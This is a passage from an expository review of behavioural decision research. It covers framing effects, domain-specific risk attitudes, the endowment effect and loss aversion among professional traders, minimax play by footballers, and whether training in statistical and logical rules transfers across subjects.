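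This is good evidence that many readers do not share the experimenter's interpretation, but weaker evidence that interpretation causes the whole effect. People reported their reading after choosing, so some may have picked the reading that made their choice look sensible. The "exactly" readers were less than a third of the sample, so a modest effect among them would have been easy to miss.

Adding the word "exactly" to the options is a more direct test. In Mandel's own version, with about 38 people in each group, it cut the gap between the two descriptions from 32 percentage points to 16, but a reduction of that size could easily have been chance. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the procedure with about 98 people in each group and still found a strong framing effect. In two recent classes with 250 students, their colleague Uri Simonsohn ran an exercise that also included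 "exactly". The certain option was chosen by 63% of students when it was described as saving 200 people and by 25% when it was described as letting 400 die.

Most early studies that described both halves of each option's outcome found no framing effect, which supports Mandel, but those studies were small. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 American adults, each of whom made four choices. With the usual half-descriptions of the sure option, 23.8% of choices were risky when the problem was about gains and 47.5% when it was about losses. With complete descriptions, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Complete descriptions therefore reduced the framing effect from about 24 percentage points to about 10.

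Even the part of the framing effect that disappeared may not be due to "at least" readings. If both versions mention the same half of the outcome, such as only the number who survive, an "at least" reading should alter both in the same way and leave no framing effect. DeKay made nine such comparisons and found an effect in seven. He suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", while "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". A model with this feature accounted for the remaining effect. He added the model after planning the study, though it also did well on his earlier data.

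Most likely, ambiguous wording produces a good part of the classic result and a smaller, real violation remains. That violation may not matter outside the laboratory. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* reserves the word "mistake" for bad performance with real consequences in natural conditions, and argues that breaking a norm in a contrived experiment does not establish one. Fisher's point that a speaker's choice of words can carry information does little to excuse the students in the disease problem, because they had no such speaker to interpret. But they also had nothing at stake, so their answers would not count as mistakes in this sense.

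### The same risk in a different story

The disease problem changes the wording but keeps the subject fixed, so it can't show content effects by itself. Kühberger describes a 2022 study by DeKay and colleagues that repeated the problem with threats to human lives, money, animals or crops, and also varied the amounts, probabilities and layout. The framing effect persisted across nearly all of these variations and averaged about 26 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman had also seen it in groups that included physicians. People's tendency to gamble more over losses therefore seems fairly general, whereas in language models it reversed in one scenario (Payne, 2025, *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*).

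A framing effect can be the same size in two subjects even if people take more risks in one than in the other. For example, people might gamble 20 percentage points less often over lives than over crops under each description, which would leave the gap between descriptions unchanged. DeKay's 2026 experiment can't show whether the subject affects risk-taking, because each of its four scenarios had a different probability: two in five for the disease, one in two for a drought, one in three for an investment and one in four for a wildfire. If people took fewer risks in one scenario, the odds might be the reason.

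Hermanns and Kokot (2023), whose experiment Payne cites, came closer to changing only the subject. They gave 3,385 people in seven European countries a version of the bomb task, which pays people according to their decisions. In its usual form there are 100 boxes, and one of them, nobody knows which, holds a bomb. A participant decides how many to collect and earns the same amount for each, but loses everything if the bomb is among them. Collecting $k$ boxes therefore earns, on average,

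$$k \times \frac{100-k}{100}$$

times the payment for one box. This is highest at 50 boxes, which is what a risk-neutral person should collect. Someone who collects 30 gives up a little average income (21 payments rather than 25) for a much better chance of keeping it.

Hermanns and Kokot told participants, at random, that the danger was a bomb, catching an infectious disease, or merely finding a box empty. People were more cautious in the disease version than in the other two, and this was true in most of the countries. Because assignment was random and nobody could actually catch anything, differences in wealth or in the value of the payment cannot explain the result. This is a content effect in the strict sense, and probably the clearest one in this area.

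It is harder to say which group went wrong. The same level of caution is as reasonable with the disease as with the bomb, and the norm requires only that people treat the two alike. The experiment also took place during the coronavirus outbreak, when a story about infection was unusually vivid. Someone might defend the difference by saying that even an imaginary infection is unpleasant to bring on oneself. That would make it a different outcome, but it would also mean giving weight to something that will not happen.

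### Risk taking in different parts of life

Most evidence that risk taking depends on the subject comes from questionnaires. In *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) asked 560 students how likely they were to do each of an initial set of 101 activities. The activities covered money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life, and included co-signing a friend's car loan, driving home after three drinks, bungee jumping and cheating in an exam. Students' willingness to take risks varied with the subject, so a student who would happily bungee jump might be cautious with money.

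These activities are nowhere near isomorphic. Bungee jumping and co-signing a loan have different odds and different stakes, and a student can accept one and refuse the other without any inconsistency. Weber and colleagues therefore also asked how risky and how beneficial the activities seemed, and analysed the answers with a simple model:

$$\text{Preference} = a \times \text{expected benefit} + b \times \text{perceived risk} + c$$

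The coefficient $b$ measures a person's attitude to perceived risk. If two people have the same negative $b$ but one thinks that bungee ropes often break, only the other will jump. Differences in risk taking from one subject to another were associated more with differences in perceived risk and benefit than with differences in $b$. The same was true of differences between men and women, with women reporting less risk taking in every area except social life.

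On this account, much of the apparent change in people's appetite for risk is a change in how much risk they believe there is. But the belief may not always come first. Someone who wants to drive home after three drinks has a motive to rate the journey as safe, and when a questionnaire asks people to rate both their willingness and the risk, researchers cannot easily tell which rating produced the other.

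*A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (Blais and Weber, 2006) reports that risk taking varied seven times as much among one person's answers as it did between people. By that ratio, stable differences between people account for about an eighth of the variation, which understates the role of a general risk-taking trait. Nearly everyone is more willing to argue with a friend than to commit a crime, and this adds to the variation within each person even if the same people take the most risks in every subject. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare people's rankings in one subject with their rankings in another.

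### Insurance and pension choices

*Pure Risk* (Dillenberger and Lu, 2026) summarises two well-known economics studies that made such comparisons using choices with real money at stake. Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) compared how much of a claim the same households chose to pay themselves (the deductible) on their car and home insurance. The households were more risk averse about their homes. "How General Are Risk Preferences?" (Einav, Finkelstein, Pascu and Cullen, 2012) found that employees' attitudes to risk also differed between their choices of insurance and of workplace pension investments. In both studies, the risk attitudes inferred from one kind of choice correlated only imperfectly with those inferred from another.

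A shift in people's average caution between subjects is different from an imperfect correlation between their choices. If every household were slightly more cautious about its home than its car, the order from boldest to most cautious could still be the same for both, and a researcher could predict one choice from the other very well. An imperfect correlation means that the order changes too. Because the order is still partly preserved, these studies count against a single risk attitude that governs every choice, but not against a general tendency.

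Researchers can infer a household's attitude to risk from an insurance choice only if they know how likely the household thinks a claim is. Suppose that paying $30 more a year lowers a deductible by $500. If the chance of a claim is 5%, the household saves an average of $25 a year, so paying the $30 shows some risk aversion. But if the household thinks the chance is 10%, it expects to save $50, and even a risk-neutral household should pay. A couple who overestimate the chance of a burst pipe and underestimate the chance of a car accident will therefore look cautious about their home and bold about their car, even though their attitude to risk is the same for both.

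Different utilities are a less promising explanation here than in the questionnaires. The household pays both deductibles out of the same wealth, so $500 is worth roughly the same whether it goes to a plumber or a garage. A burst pipe could bring other expenses and make cash scarcer, but that effect would have to be large to matter for a few hundred dollars.

The insurance studies and the bomb task both suggest that people's risk choices depend to some extent on the subject. The two methods have different weaknesses, so it is less likely that either result comes only from a flaw in the method. The insurance choices are real and sometimes expensive, but the contracts differ in more than their subject. The bomb task has the same structure in every version, though the stakes are small and the disease is imaginary.

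### When a difference breaks the norm

Wealth can change the right choice even when the subject stays the same, as with Bernoulli's lottery ticket. Researchers who compared a poor clinic's choices about medicine with a rich player's choices about tokens could therefore find a large difference and wrongly attribute it to the subject.

Dillenberger and Lu propose a test that removes such differences in value. The researcher first finds outcomes in two subjects that the chooser values equally when they are certain, and then offers gambles over them with the same probabilities. If $x$ is exactly as good as $y$, and $x'$ is exactly as good as $y'$, expected utility requires

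$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(x') = \tfrac{1}{2}u(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(y')$$

so the two gambles must be equally good as well. Their example is a traveller who values a holiday in Rome at $3,000, one in New York at $2,950 and one in Barcelona at $2,800, and who is risk neutral about money. An even chance of Rome or Barcelona should be worth $2,900 to this traveller, who should therefore prefer a sure trip to New York. If the traveller prefers the gamble, no assignment of utilities to the three cities and the sums of money can explain it.

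Dillenberger and Lu cite a 2024 experiment in which people were considerably more risk averse with Amazon credit than with goods of the same monetary value. In another experiment, about holidays, some people preferred an even chance of two destinations to a sure trip to the one they liked better. This violates expected utility theory if the only outcomes are the two destinations. It makes sense if people enjoy the surprise, and some travel firms sell trips without telling customers the destination until shortly before they leave. Counting surprise as part of the outcome makes the choice consistent with the theory, but a researcher should then check that people also pay for surprise when nothing else about the trip's value is uncertain.

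Researchers have not usually run this test. Dillenberger and Lu point out that the insurance studies did not separate people's attitudes to risk from how much they valued the outcomes, so the results do not by themselves show that anyone violated expected utility. The disease problem with complete descriptions is better evidence of a violation because its outcomes are identical and do not need to be matched.

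The test can also show that people group choices differently from the researcher. Dillenberger and Lu's traveller treats gambles over mountain holidays exactly like gambles over money, and treats only gambles over city holidays differently. A researcher who sorted the choices into "travel" and "finance" would therefore use the wrong set of gambles to predict the traveller's choice between the Alps and the Rockies.

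## Studies of professionals inside and outside their own trade

Most participants in the experiments on card rules, syllogisms and gambles were students or members of the public with no practice at the task. Professionals make the same kind of decision hundreds of times and lose money or clients when they decide badly, so they may learn to avoid errors that students make. An experimenter can test whether those errors return by giving professionals a problem with the same structure from outside their work.

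### Card traders and the endowment effect

Much of the evidence comes from the economist John List, who ran experiments at shows where collectors and dealers trade sports cards and memorabilia. He studied the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. In the classic 1989 demonstration, Jack Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each a swap. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, reports that 89% of the mug owners and 90% of the chocolate owners kept what they had.

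Some people prefer mugs and others prefer chocolate, but chance decides who gets which. If a share $p$ of people prefer the mug, then $1-p$ of the mug owners should swap, and so should $p$ of the chocolate owners. The average of the two swap rates should therefore be

$$\frac{(1-p) + p}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

whatever $p$ is. A much lower rate means that ownership itself affected people's choices.

In 2003 List published a version of this experiment set at a card show. Visitors filled in a survey, received one of two similarly valued pieces of memorabilia as payment, and could then swap it for the other. About 45% of dealers swapped. Among the other visitors, 20% of those given one item and 26% of those given the other swapped, according to Al-Ubaydli and List (2016), in *Field Experiments in Markets*. Among these non-dealers, 47% of those who made at least six trades a month swapped, compared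 with 7% of those who traded less.

Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, point out that the experienced traders had typically been trading for several years. List also ran four sessions with the same people, a week apart, and found that the endowment effect declined but did not disappear, so if trading removes it, it does so slowly.

These visitors were choosing between things of a kind they already traded. List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, returned to mugs and chocolate bars with more than 375 people at such a market. The most experienced card traders, who made eleven or more trades a month, again showed a smaller endowment effect. This is transfer to new content, since nobody learns how much they like a mug by pricing baseball cards for years. List found that experienced traders had learned mainly about selling, and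 were more willing to part with what they owned.

People who swapped at random would also swap about half the time, so a swap rate near one half does not prove good judgement. That hardly matters when the two goods are worth about the same, but it means these experiments measure reluctance to trade rather than skill in trading. Experience with cards also does not seem to make people rational in general. Al-Ubaydli and List describe a study of children at a card market in which 38% of those with trading experience still made choices that no consistent set of preferences could explain.

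### Learning or selection

Dealers may have been less prone to the endowment effect before they started trading. Someone who hates parting with possessions is unlikely to take up card dealing, and may lose money and leave if they try. Dealers at a card show would then show no endowment effect even if trading had taught them nothing. List's earlier studies tried to separate learning from selection statistically, but, as he acknowledges, the results depend on his modelling assumptions. The distinction matters for training people or language models to resist the effect, because training can reproduce only the part of dealers' resistance that they learned.

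In his 2011 study, List assigned trading experience himself. At a show near Chicago in September 2007, he recruited 60 people who made no trades in a typical month. He split them into two halves by the hour they came to his table. One half received about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia chosen to attract local dealers, plus a ticket in a $500 lottery for every trade they made. The other half got neither. List tested everyone with a swap on the first day and again in December and February, using different goods each time.

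| Share who swapped | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices given goods and paid to trade | 10% | 34% | 55% |
| Novices left alone | 13% | 11% | 21% |

Selection cannot easily explain the gap in February, because the groups started out alike and only three people missed any of the later sessions. List suggests that chance could have made the effect look larger than it is, since each group had about 30 people. He also suggests that the people he had rewarded for trading may have felt that he wanted them to trade at his table too. A swap rate slightly above one half fits this second explanation, which would mean that they had learned about List's wishes rather than about trading.

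### What trading teaches

*Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, a 2010 experimental paper by Engelmann and Hollard, distinguishes uncertainty about which good is better from uncertainty about the trade itself, such as a fear of being cheated or of offending the person who gave you the mug. Experience with cards can reduce the first kind only for cards. If experienced traders have learned that swapping is usually safe, they can apply that to any good, including mugs.

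To test this, Engelmann and Hollard put 74 people, mostly economics students in Martinique, through three rounds of trading with everyday goods such as coffee, rice and notepads. In some sessions trading was optional. In the others, anyone who ended a round with the same type of good they started with had to give it back and left that round with nothing. Afterwards each person, alone with an experimenter, could swap a rewritable DVD for a pack of paper or vice versa.

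The average swap rate was 32% after free trading and 46% after forced trading. Both groups had the same experience with the goods, so better knowledge of the goods cannot explain the difference. But the sample was small, and a direct test of whether the endowment effect was weaker after forced trading fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054).

The result could explain why learning is so slow at card shows. People who can choose when to trade avoid the trades that make them uneasy, and those are the trades that would show them their unease is misplaced. Consistent with this, the ten people who had traded two or three times in the free sessions were no more willing to swap afterwards than the ten who had never traded, though groups this small are weak evidence by themselves.

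Forced trading may also have led people to think that the experimenter wanted them to trade. Engelmann and Hollard reply that a wish to please the experimenter is a worry about the trade rather than about the goods. This reply preserves their distinction but makes the result less useful, because what people learn about one experimenter's wishes does not apply to anyone else. Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment effect theory, subject misconceptions and enhancement effect theory*, argue that experimenters can make the related gap between buying and selling prices appear or disappear by changing their procedures, in which case experienced traders may just be harder to confuse.

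More contact with markets does not always reduce the endowment effect. Al-Ubaydli and List cite an experiment with hunter-gatherers in which only those with more exposure to modern society showed the effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone starts with the bias and loses it by trading. Perhaps some contact with markets creates the bias and much more contact removes it, but none of these studies followed the same people from one stage to the other.

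### Dealers in an unfamiliar role

Card dealers also face the winner's curse. When several people bid for something that is worth the same to all of them, such as a sealed pack of cards, the highest bidder is probably the one who overestimated its value most. A sensible bidder therefore bids below their own estimate. Harrison and List (2007), in *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments*, tested dealers and other visitors to a card show with an abstract item worth $94.33. The bidders did not know its value, and each received an estimate that could be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, which was $6 or $12. With $N$ bidders, a bidder expects to lose money on winning unless

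$$\text{bid} < \text{estimate} - \frac{N-1}{N+1}\,\varepsilon$$

With four bidders, the reduction has to be at least 60% of $\varepsilon$. Non-dealers reduced their bids by only 40% of it, while dealers reduced theirs by 93%. If the estimate could be off by $12, a bidder would need to take off at least $7.20. At these rates, non-dealers would take off about $4.80 and dealers about $11.20. So the dealers' caution carried over to a laboratory game unrelated to cards.

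Harrison and List then picked one bidder at random to be an insider who knew the exact value, whereas at a card show the dealer usually knows more. Dealers who bid against an insider were 24 percentage points more likely to bid too much than dealers in auctions without one. The new role was also more demanding, since outsiders in a four-person auction had to reduce their bids by 69% of $\varepsilon$ rather than 60%. That may account for part of the increase, and the dealers' excess bids were small in dollar terms. The experiment is still informative because the same kind of professional did well in one role and worse in another within the same type of auction.

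Construction executives did less well in the laboratory than dealers. Harrison and List quote a 1996 study by Douglas Dyer and John Kagel, who concluded that executives avoided the winner's curse at work through rules of thumb specific to their situation, which they could not apply in a laboratory auction. The construction industry had also developed ways for bidders to escape mistaken bids. Some of the executives' apparent rationality therefore came from industry customs that they could hardly take into a laboratory.

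Selection also complicates the laboratory evidence on experience. In earlier experiments, "super-experienced" students, who had taken part in at least two previous auction experiments, mostly avoided the winner's curse. But the experimenters had not invited back anyone who went bankrupt in the earlier rounds.

### Professionals who show the bias at work

Professionals can carry resistance to a bias into a new setting only if they have it in their own, and several professions do not seem to have it. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked 424 physicians, along with patients and graduate students, to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. One description gave the number of survivors. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years,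 while for radiation the numbers are 100, 77 and 22. The other description gave the corresponding deaths. Among physicians, 84% of those who read about survival chose surgery, compared with only 50% of those who read about deaths.

This framing effect was no smaller among physicians than among patients. Physicians get a lot of practice with survival figures in training, but they rarely see the same case described both ways, so they have few chances to notice that the wording matters. Those in the study were also in an unusual role, choosing as if they were patients rather than advising them. McNeil and colleagues found something closer to a content effect as well. Surgery was more attractive when the treatments had their real names than when they had neutral labels and the same statistics. That isn't clearly a mistake, because a reader who sees the names may recall relevant facts that the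 statistics omit, such as side effects.

Estate agents were susceptible to anchoring, in which an initial number pulls later estimates towards it. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale took agents and students round a real house in Tucson and gave them detailed information, varying only the asking price. Kahneman calculated in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that a $10,000 difference in the asking price moved the agents' estimates of the house's value by about $4,100 and the students' by about $4,800. Unlike the students, the agents denied that the asking price had influenced them.

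It is defensible for the asking price to have some influence on an agent's estimate, since a seller may know things about a house that a visitor cannot see. But the agents denied this influence, which weakens the defence, because someone who deliberately uses the asking price as evidence should be able to say so. Agents also get poor feedback on this error. If the asking price influences what buyers pay, the sale price will often seem to confirm an estimate that relied on it.

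Futures traders get far more feedback than physicians or estate agents, and List expected them to resist myopic loss aversion. People with this bias give losses more weight than gains and evaluate their investments over short periods, so frequent news of small losses puts them off a good investment. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (2002, published in 2005), Haigh and List tested 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students. In each of nine rounds, participants chose how many of 100 units to bet. They had a one-third chance of gaining two and a half times their stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. Some placed a bet and saw the result every round, while others fixed their bets for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

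Suppose a loss counts $\delta$ times as much as a gain of the same size. A single bet of one unit is then attractive if

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2.5) - \tfrac{2}{3}\delta > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } \delta < 1.25$$

Over three rounds, one win makes up for two losses, so only three losses in a row leave the bettor worse off. The condition for three bets taken together is

$$\tfrac{1}{27}(7.5) + \tfrac{6}{27}(4) + \tfrac{12}{27}(0.5) - \tfrac{8}{27}(3\delta) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } \delta < 1.56$$

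Someone who weighs losses 1.4 times as heavily as gains would refuse each bet separately but accept the same three bets as a block. Students bet 51 units on average when they saw every result and 62.5 when they saw combined results. Traders averaged 45 and nearly 75, a gap more than twice as large.

The traders were not worse than students in every respect. The bet has a positive expected value, so a risk-neutral person would stake all 100 units, and traders who saw combined results came closer to that than students did. Most of the extra gap came from these larger bets, since the difference between traders and students who saw every result was not statistically significant. The comparison also says little about what trading does to people, because traders choose their occupation and differ from students in age and income. (The sample included brokers, clerks and other exchange staff, although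 Haigh and List found no difference between them and the traders proper.)

A later experiment makes it unlikely that the traders just failed to apply good habits to an artificial game. *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (Larson, List and Metcalfe, 2016) studied professional currency traders who thought they were only testing a new trading platform. Some saw the price of a fund every second and others every four hours. Those who saw it less often invested 33% more in the fund and made 53% more profit. Both groups could trade at any time. This answers an objection to Haigh and List's design, in which people with less feedback also had less freedom to change their bets.

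Larson and colleagues designed the fund to tend to rise, so the larger investments led almost automatically to the higher profits. About a third of the traders who registered never logged in, and the analysis excluded those who made no trades. Still, these professionals, including those with many years of experience, showed the bias in a setting very like their own work.

Engelmann and Hollard had reason to expect this difference between cards and gambles, because someone who swaps many goods can learn that swapping is safe, but the uncertainty in a gamble remains no matter how often they take it. Consistent with this, Al-Ubaydli and List report that traders at the Chicago exchange also showed the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that violates expected utility.

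### Footballers and minimax play

The longest dispute about whether professional skill carries over concerns penalty kicks. A kicker who always shoots to the same side is easy to stop, so both kicker and goalkeeper have to be unpredictable. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij turned this into a card game, in which each player secretly chooses card A or B. The kicker's chance of winning the round is:

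| | Goalkeeper plays A | Goalkeeper plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker plays A | 60% | 95% |
| Kicker plays B | 90% | 70% |

A kicker who always plays B will win only 70% of rounds once the goalkeeper notices and plays B too. One who plays each card half the time wins 75% of rounds against A and 82.5% against B, so a clever goalkeeper will play A. The minimax strategy is the mixture whose worst result is as good as possible. Here the kicker should play A with the probability $p$ that makes the goalkeeper's choice irrelevant:

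$$0.60p + 0.90(1-p) = 0.95p + 0.70(1-p), \quad \text{so } p = \tfrac{4}{11} \approx 0.36$$

The kicker then wins 79.1% of rounds whatever the goalkeeper does. By the same reasoning, the goalkeeper should play A with probability 5/11, or about 0.45. Each choice must also be independent of the ones before it, since an opponent can exploit a pattern even if the overall proportions are right. People who try to be random usually switch too often.

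In *Experientia Docet* (2008), Palacios-Huerta and Volij had professional kickers and goalkeepers from Spanish clubs play this game with cards, without presenting it as football. The professionals chose cards in nearly the right proportions and without detectable patterns from one round to the next, whereas students were far from the optimum. The professionals also did well in a game that was new to them, devised by Barry O'Neill in 1987. Each player has three ordinary cards and a joker, and should play the joker 40% of the time and each ordinary card 20% of the time. Taken at face value, these results show that the professionals' skill transferred from penalty kicks to a card game with the same structure, and then to one with a different structure.

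John Wooders re-examined the data in *Does Experience Teach?* (2010) and found that the professional footballers had not been playing at random. A professional who used a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too rarely in the second. If play were random, a player's card use in the first half would not predict their use in the second. Someone who plays the joker with a probability of 0.4 in each of 200 rounds will play it 80 times on average, but the total will differ from 80 by seven or more about a third of the time. The spread of the professionals' totals did not match what such play should produce. By these measures, the students were closer to minimax play than the professionals were.

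In Wooders's analysis, the professionals still do better on overall proportions. But a player can get the proportions right by keeping a rough count and correcting any imbalance, much as someone faking coin tosses might make sure that half are heads. That is a different skill from being unpredictable, and it is less useful against an observant opponent.

Levitt, List and Reiley (2010), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, then ran both games with new participants, including American professional footballers, bridge professionals, world-class poker players and students. None of the four groups played close to minimax. The poker players' results are the strongest evidence against general transfer, since these players are used to playing cards for high stakes against opponents who look for patterns. After testing some professionals against programmed computer opponents and questioning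 others, Levitt and colleagues concluded that the professionals probably could not transfer their skill at randomising from a familiar setting to an unfamiliar one.

The case that footballers carry minimax play into the laboratory is weak, given Wooders's objections to the original Spanish data and the failure to reproduce the result in four groups. The conflicting results could still have other explanations. The two samples of footballers may differ in how many regularly take or face penalties. The games also give players little reason to try hard. A kicker who plays each card half the time wins only about four fewer rounds in a hundred than one who plays optimally, even if the goalkeeper exploits the mistake perfectly. Small differences in motivation or instructions could therefore lead to different results.

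A later experiment suggests that familiar cues help. *Blind Stealing* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2015) compared experienced online poker players with novices in a simplified version of Texas hold 'em. The experienced players started out closer to the optimal rates of betting and calling, but their play still varied too much to be optimal. Levitt and colleagues' poker players, by contrast, got little benefit from their experience in games that did not look like poker.

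### What successful transfer had in common

The currency traders received news every second and it made their bias worse, so frequent feedback is not enough. Feedback seems to help when it shows people that a particular habit costs them money. A dealer who overpays for a sealed pack finds out on opening it, and someone made to swap coffee for rice learns that nothing bad happens. A currency trader who sells after a small loss may never find out what a calmer investor would have earned.

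Similarity in the task seems to matter more than similarity in the goods. Offering a mug for a chocolate bar is the same act as offering one card for another, and bidding for an abstract item is much like bidding for a sealed pack. The kicker's card game has the same structure as a penalty kick but almost nothing else in common with it. A problem can therefore have the same structure as a professional's work without prompting them to do what they do at work.

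The effect of cues is harder to isolate, because List changed the goods but recruited and tested people at the market. The stalls, the dealers and the habit of haggling may have reminded experienced traders to treat a mug as something to trade. Testing the same traders with the same mugs in a hospital waiting room would show how much the setting contributed. The closest to such a test was a set of auctions in which Harrison and List randomly assigned dealers to familiar or unfamiliar roles. Dealers overbid more often in the unfamiliar roles.

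## Training studies: what people carry from one subject to another

Dealers and poker players mostly chose their own experience, so it is hard to tell what it taught them. In a training study, the experimenter decides who learns a rule and then tests everyone on problems about other subjects.

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists expected little from such training. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* quotes Edward Thorndike, who wrote in 1906 that training in one thing has much less general influence than people suppose. In 1980 Allen Newell still held that the problem-solving skills people learn are mostly specific to the task.

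### Teaching the law of large numbers

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, challenged this view by teaching people the law of large numbers. It states that a larger random sample is likely to be closer to the population it comes from. In the lesson, an experimenter drew gumballs from an urn in which 70% were blue. If the true share is $p$, the share in a random sample of $n$ typically misses it by about

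$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 46 percentage points for a single gumball, 23 for four and 9 for twenty-five.

The participants were 347 adults and high school students in New Jersey. Some learned the law of large numbers from the urn, some read three worked examples, some did both, and others had no training. The longest training took about 25 minutes. Everyone then answered everyday problems, 15 of which called for the law. In one, a man plays two slot machines for a few minutes and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about the odds. Other problems were about car repairs or choosing a college.

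Untrained people used some statistical reasoning in 42% of their answers. That rose to 56% for people taught only the rule, 54% for those given only the examples and 64% for those given both. A group given just a one-sentence definition and a brief example reached 44%, so a reminder was not enough to produce these gains.

All the worked examples were about measurable things, such as results in sport, but they helped just as much with problems about lotteries and personal impressions. In a second experiment, 166 Michigan students learned the rule from examples about chance devices, measurable things or personal impressions. The trained groups gave statistical answers 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 53% for untrained students. No group did especially well on the kind of content it had studied compared with the other kinds.

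This transfer is impressive, but the test made it easier. The booklet told trained people that the law would help with many of the problems, so they only had to work out which ones and how. The kinds of content were also very broad, and someone whose examples cover both basketball and car repairs has already seen the rule in varied settings. Fong and colleagues accept that narrower subjects might have given a different result, and that testing people right after the lesson probably helped.

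In 1991, Geoffrey Fong and Richard Nisbett taught students the law of large numbers using examples about either sport or ability testing, then tested them on both subjects, either immediately or two weeks later. Students tested immediately did equally well on both. Those tested after two weeks did worse on the subject their examples had not covered, though still better than students without training. The immediate results therefore overstated how general the learning was.

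Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, objected that most college students still did not apply the training to the problems. This doesn't contradict the finding, because an average can rise reliably while most answers stay the same. But it raises the question of why someone who has learned an abstract rule uses it on one problem and ignores it on the next.

Some trained people also used the rule where they shouldn't have. Fong and colleagues included seven questions in which the sample was already large, though sometimes biased. On three of them, about 16% of trained people wrongly complained that the sample was too small, compared with about 10% of untrained people. Training made little difference on the other four. The effect was small, but a test that included only problems requiring the rule would have missed it.

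### Knowing a rule and noticing that it applies

A person who doesn't use a rule may not know it, or may not notice that it applies. Fong and colleagues separately scored how often people used statistical reasoning and how good that reasoning was. In their first experiment, people reasoned statistically in 75% of answers about chance devices, 48% of answers about measurable things and 33% of answers about personal impressions. Of those statistical answers, 63%, 53% and 55% respectively were good, and the differences were not significant.

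So content seems to have affected whether people thought of the rule much more than how well they used it. The comparison may slightly overstate how well people use the rule on the harder content, because the few who think of sample size when choosing a college may also understand it best.

A problem about restaurants separates the two more clearly. A traveller has an excellent first meal at a restaurant, goes back and is disappointed. This often happens because one superb meal is partly luck. Only 5% of students who had never taken statistics offered an explanation of this kind. In another version the traveller cannot read the menu and picks a dish by dropping a pencil on it, and 50% of such students then mentioned chance. The pencil did not improve their reasoning, however. Only about 10% of untrained students' statistical answers were good, against almost 80% for research staff, nearly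 all of them scientists with doctorates who had taken many statistics courses. (The scientists surely differed from the students in other ways too.)

The pencil works because it makes the role of chance obvious. *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) lists this among the conditions in which people use statistical rules, along with a clear sampling process and a culture that treats the event as a matter of chance.

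To see whether people would use the rule without a prompt, Fong and colleagues had an interviewer phone 193 men taking an introductory statistics course and ask for their opinions on sport. She called half of them in the first week and half in the last, and none suspected a connection with the course. When asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season, 16% of the men called in the first week gave a statistical answer, compared with 37% of those called in the last. On a question about early-season batting averages, the shares were 50% and 70%.

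Two other questions showed no improvement. One asked whether the better of two squash players should choose a long or a short tie-breaker. The law of large numbers applies here too, because playing more points gives a larger sample of each player's skill. Fong and colleagues had no explanation for the lack of improvement. The survey shows that some students can use a rule outside the classroom without being told to, but many still don't after a whole term of teaching.

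One remedy is to teach a rule that includes the cue for when to use it. *Crafting a Critical Thinking Course that Sticks with Students* (Daily Nous, 2026) describes a course that teaches students that "if something impresses, it probably regresses". The saying includes both the cue, an extreme result, and the prediction that a less extreme result will probably follow.

### Logic courses and graduate degrees

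Logic has been harder to teach in this way, at least when the test is Wason's selection task, a card puzzle. In 1986 Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver found that a one-term university course in logic barely changed students' performance on the task. A short lesson on the logic of "if" helped only when it came with worked examples of selection problems. But a short lesson on obligations, which explained what to check when a rule says somebody must do something, did help.

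Their explanation was that people already reason about obligations, so the lesson improved something they would use anyway, whereas people do nothing in daily life that corresponds to the logician's "if". The work on statistics is consistent with this. Fong and colleagues deliberately chose problems that some untrained people already answered statistically (slightly over 20% of the time even for problems about personal impressions), and they warn that brief training may only affect problems of that sort.

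Logic courses may still teach something general. Nearly everybody fails the abstract selection task, so it is a harsh test of any course. *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching* (Stenning, 1995) found significant transfer from undergraduate logic courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems.

Longer training has similar effects. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) compared graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry on problems about everyday life. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved reasoning about statistics and confounded causes. Training in psychology, medicine and law improved reasoning with "if" statements. Training in chemistry improved none of these kinds of reasoning.

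The differences match what the subjects teach. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with uncertain evidence about people, and lawyers with conditions and obligations, while chemists can often rely on laws with few exceptions. The chemists are a useful comparison group because they also spent years in demanding study, so the others' gains can't come just from getting older or working hard. But students choose their own subject, and future psychologists may have been readier to learn statistics. A degree also combines explicit rules with hundreds of examples, and the study cannot separate their effects.

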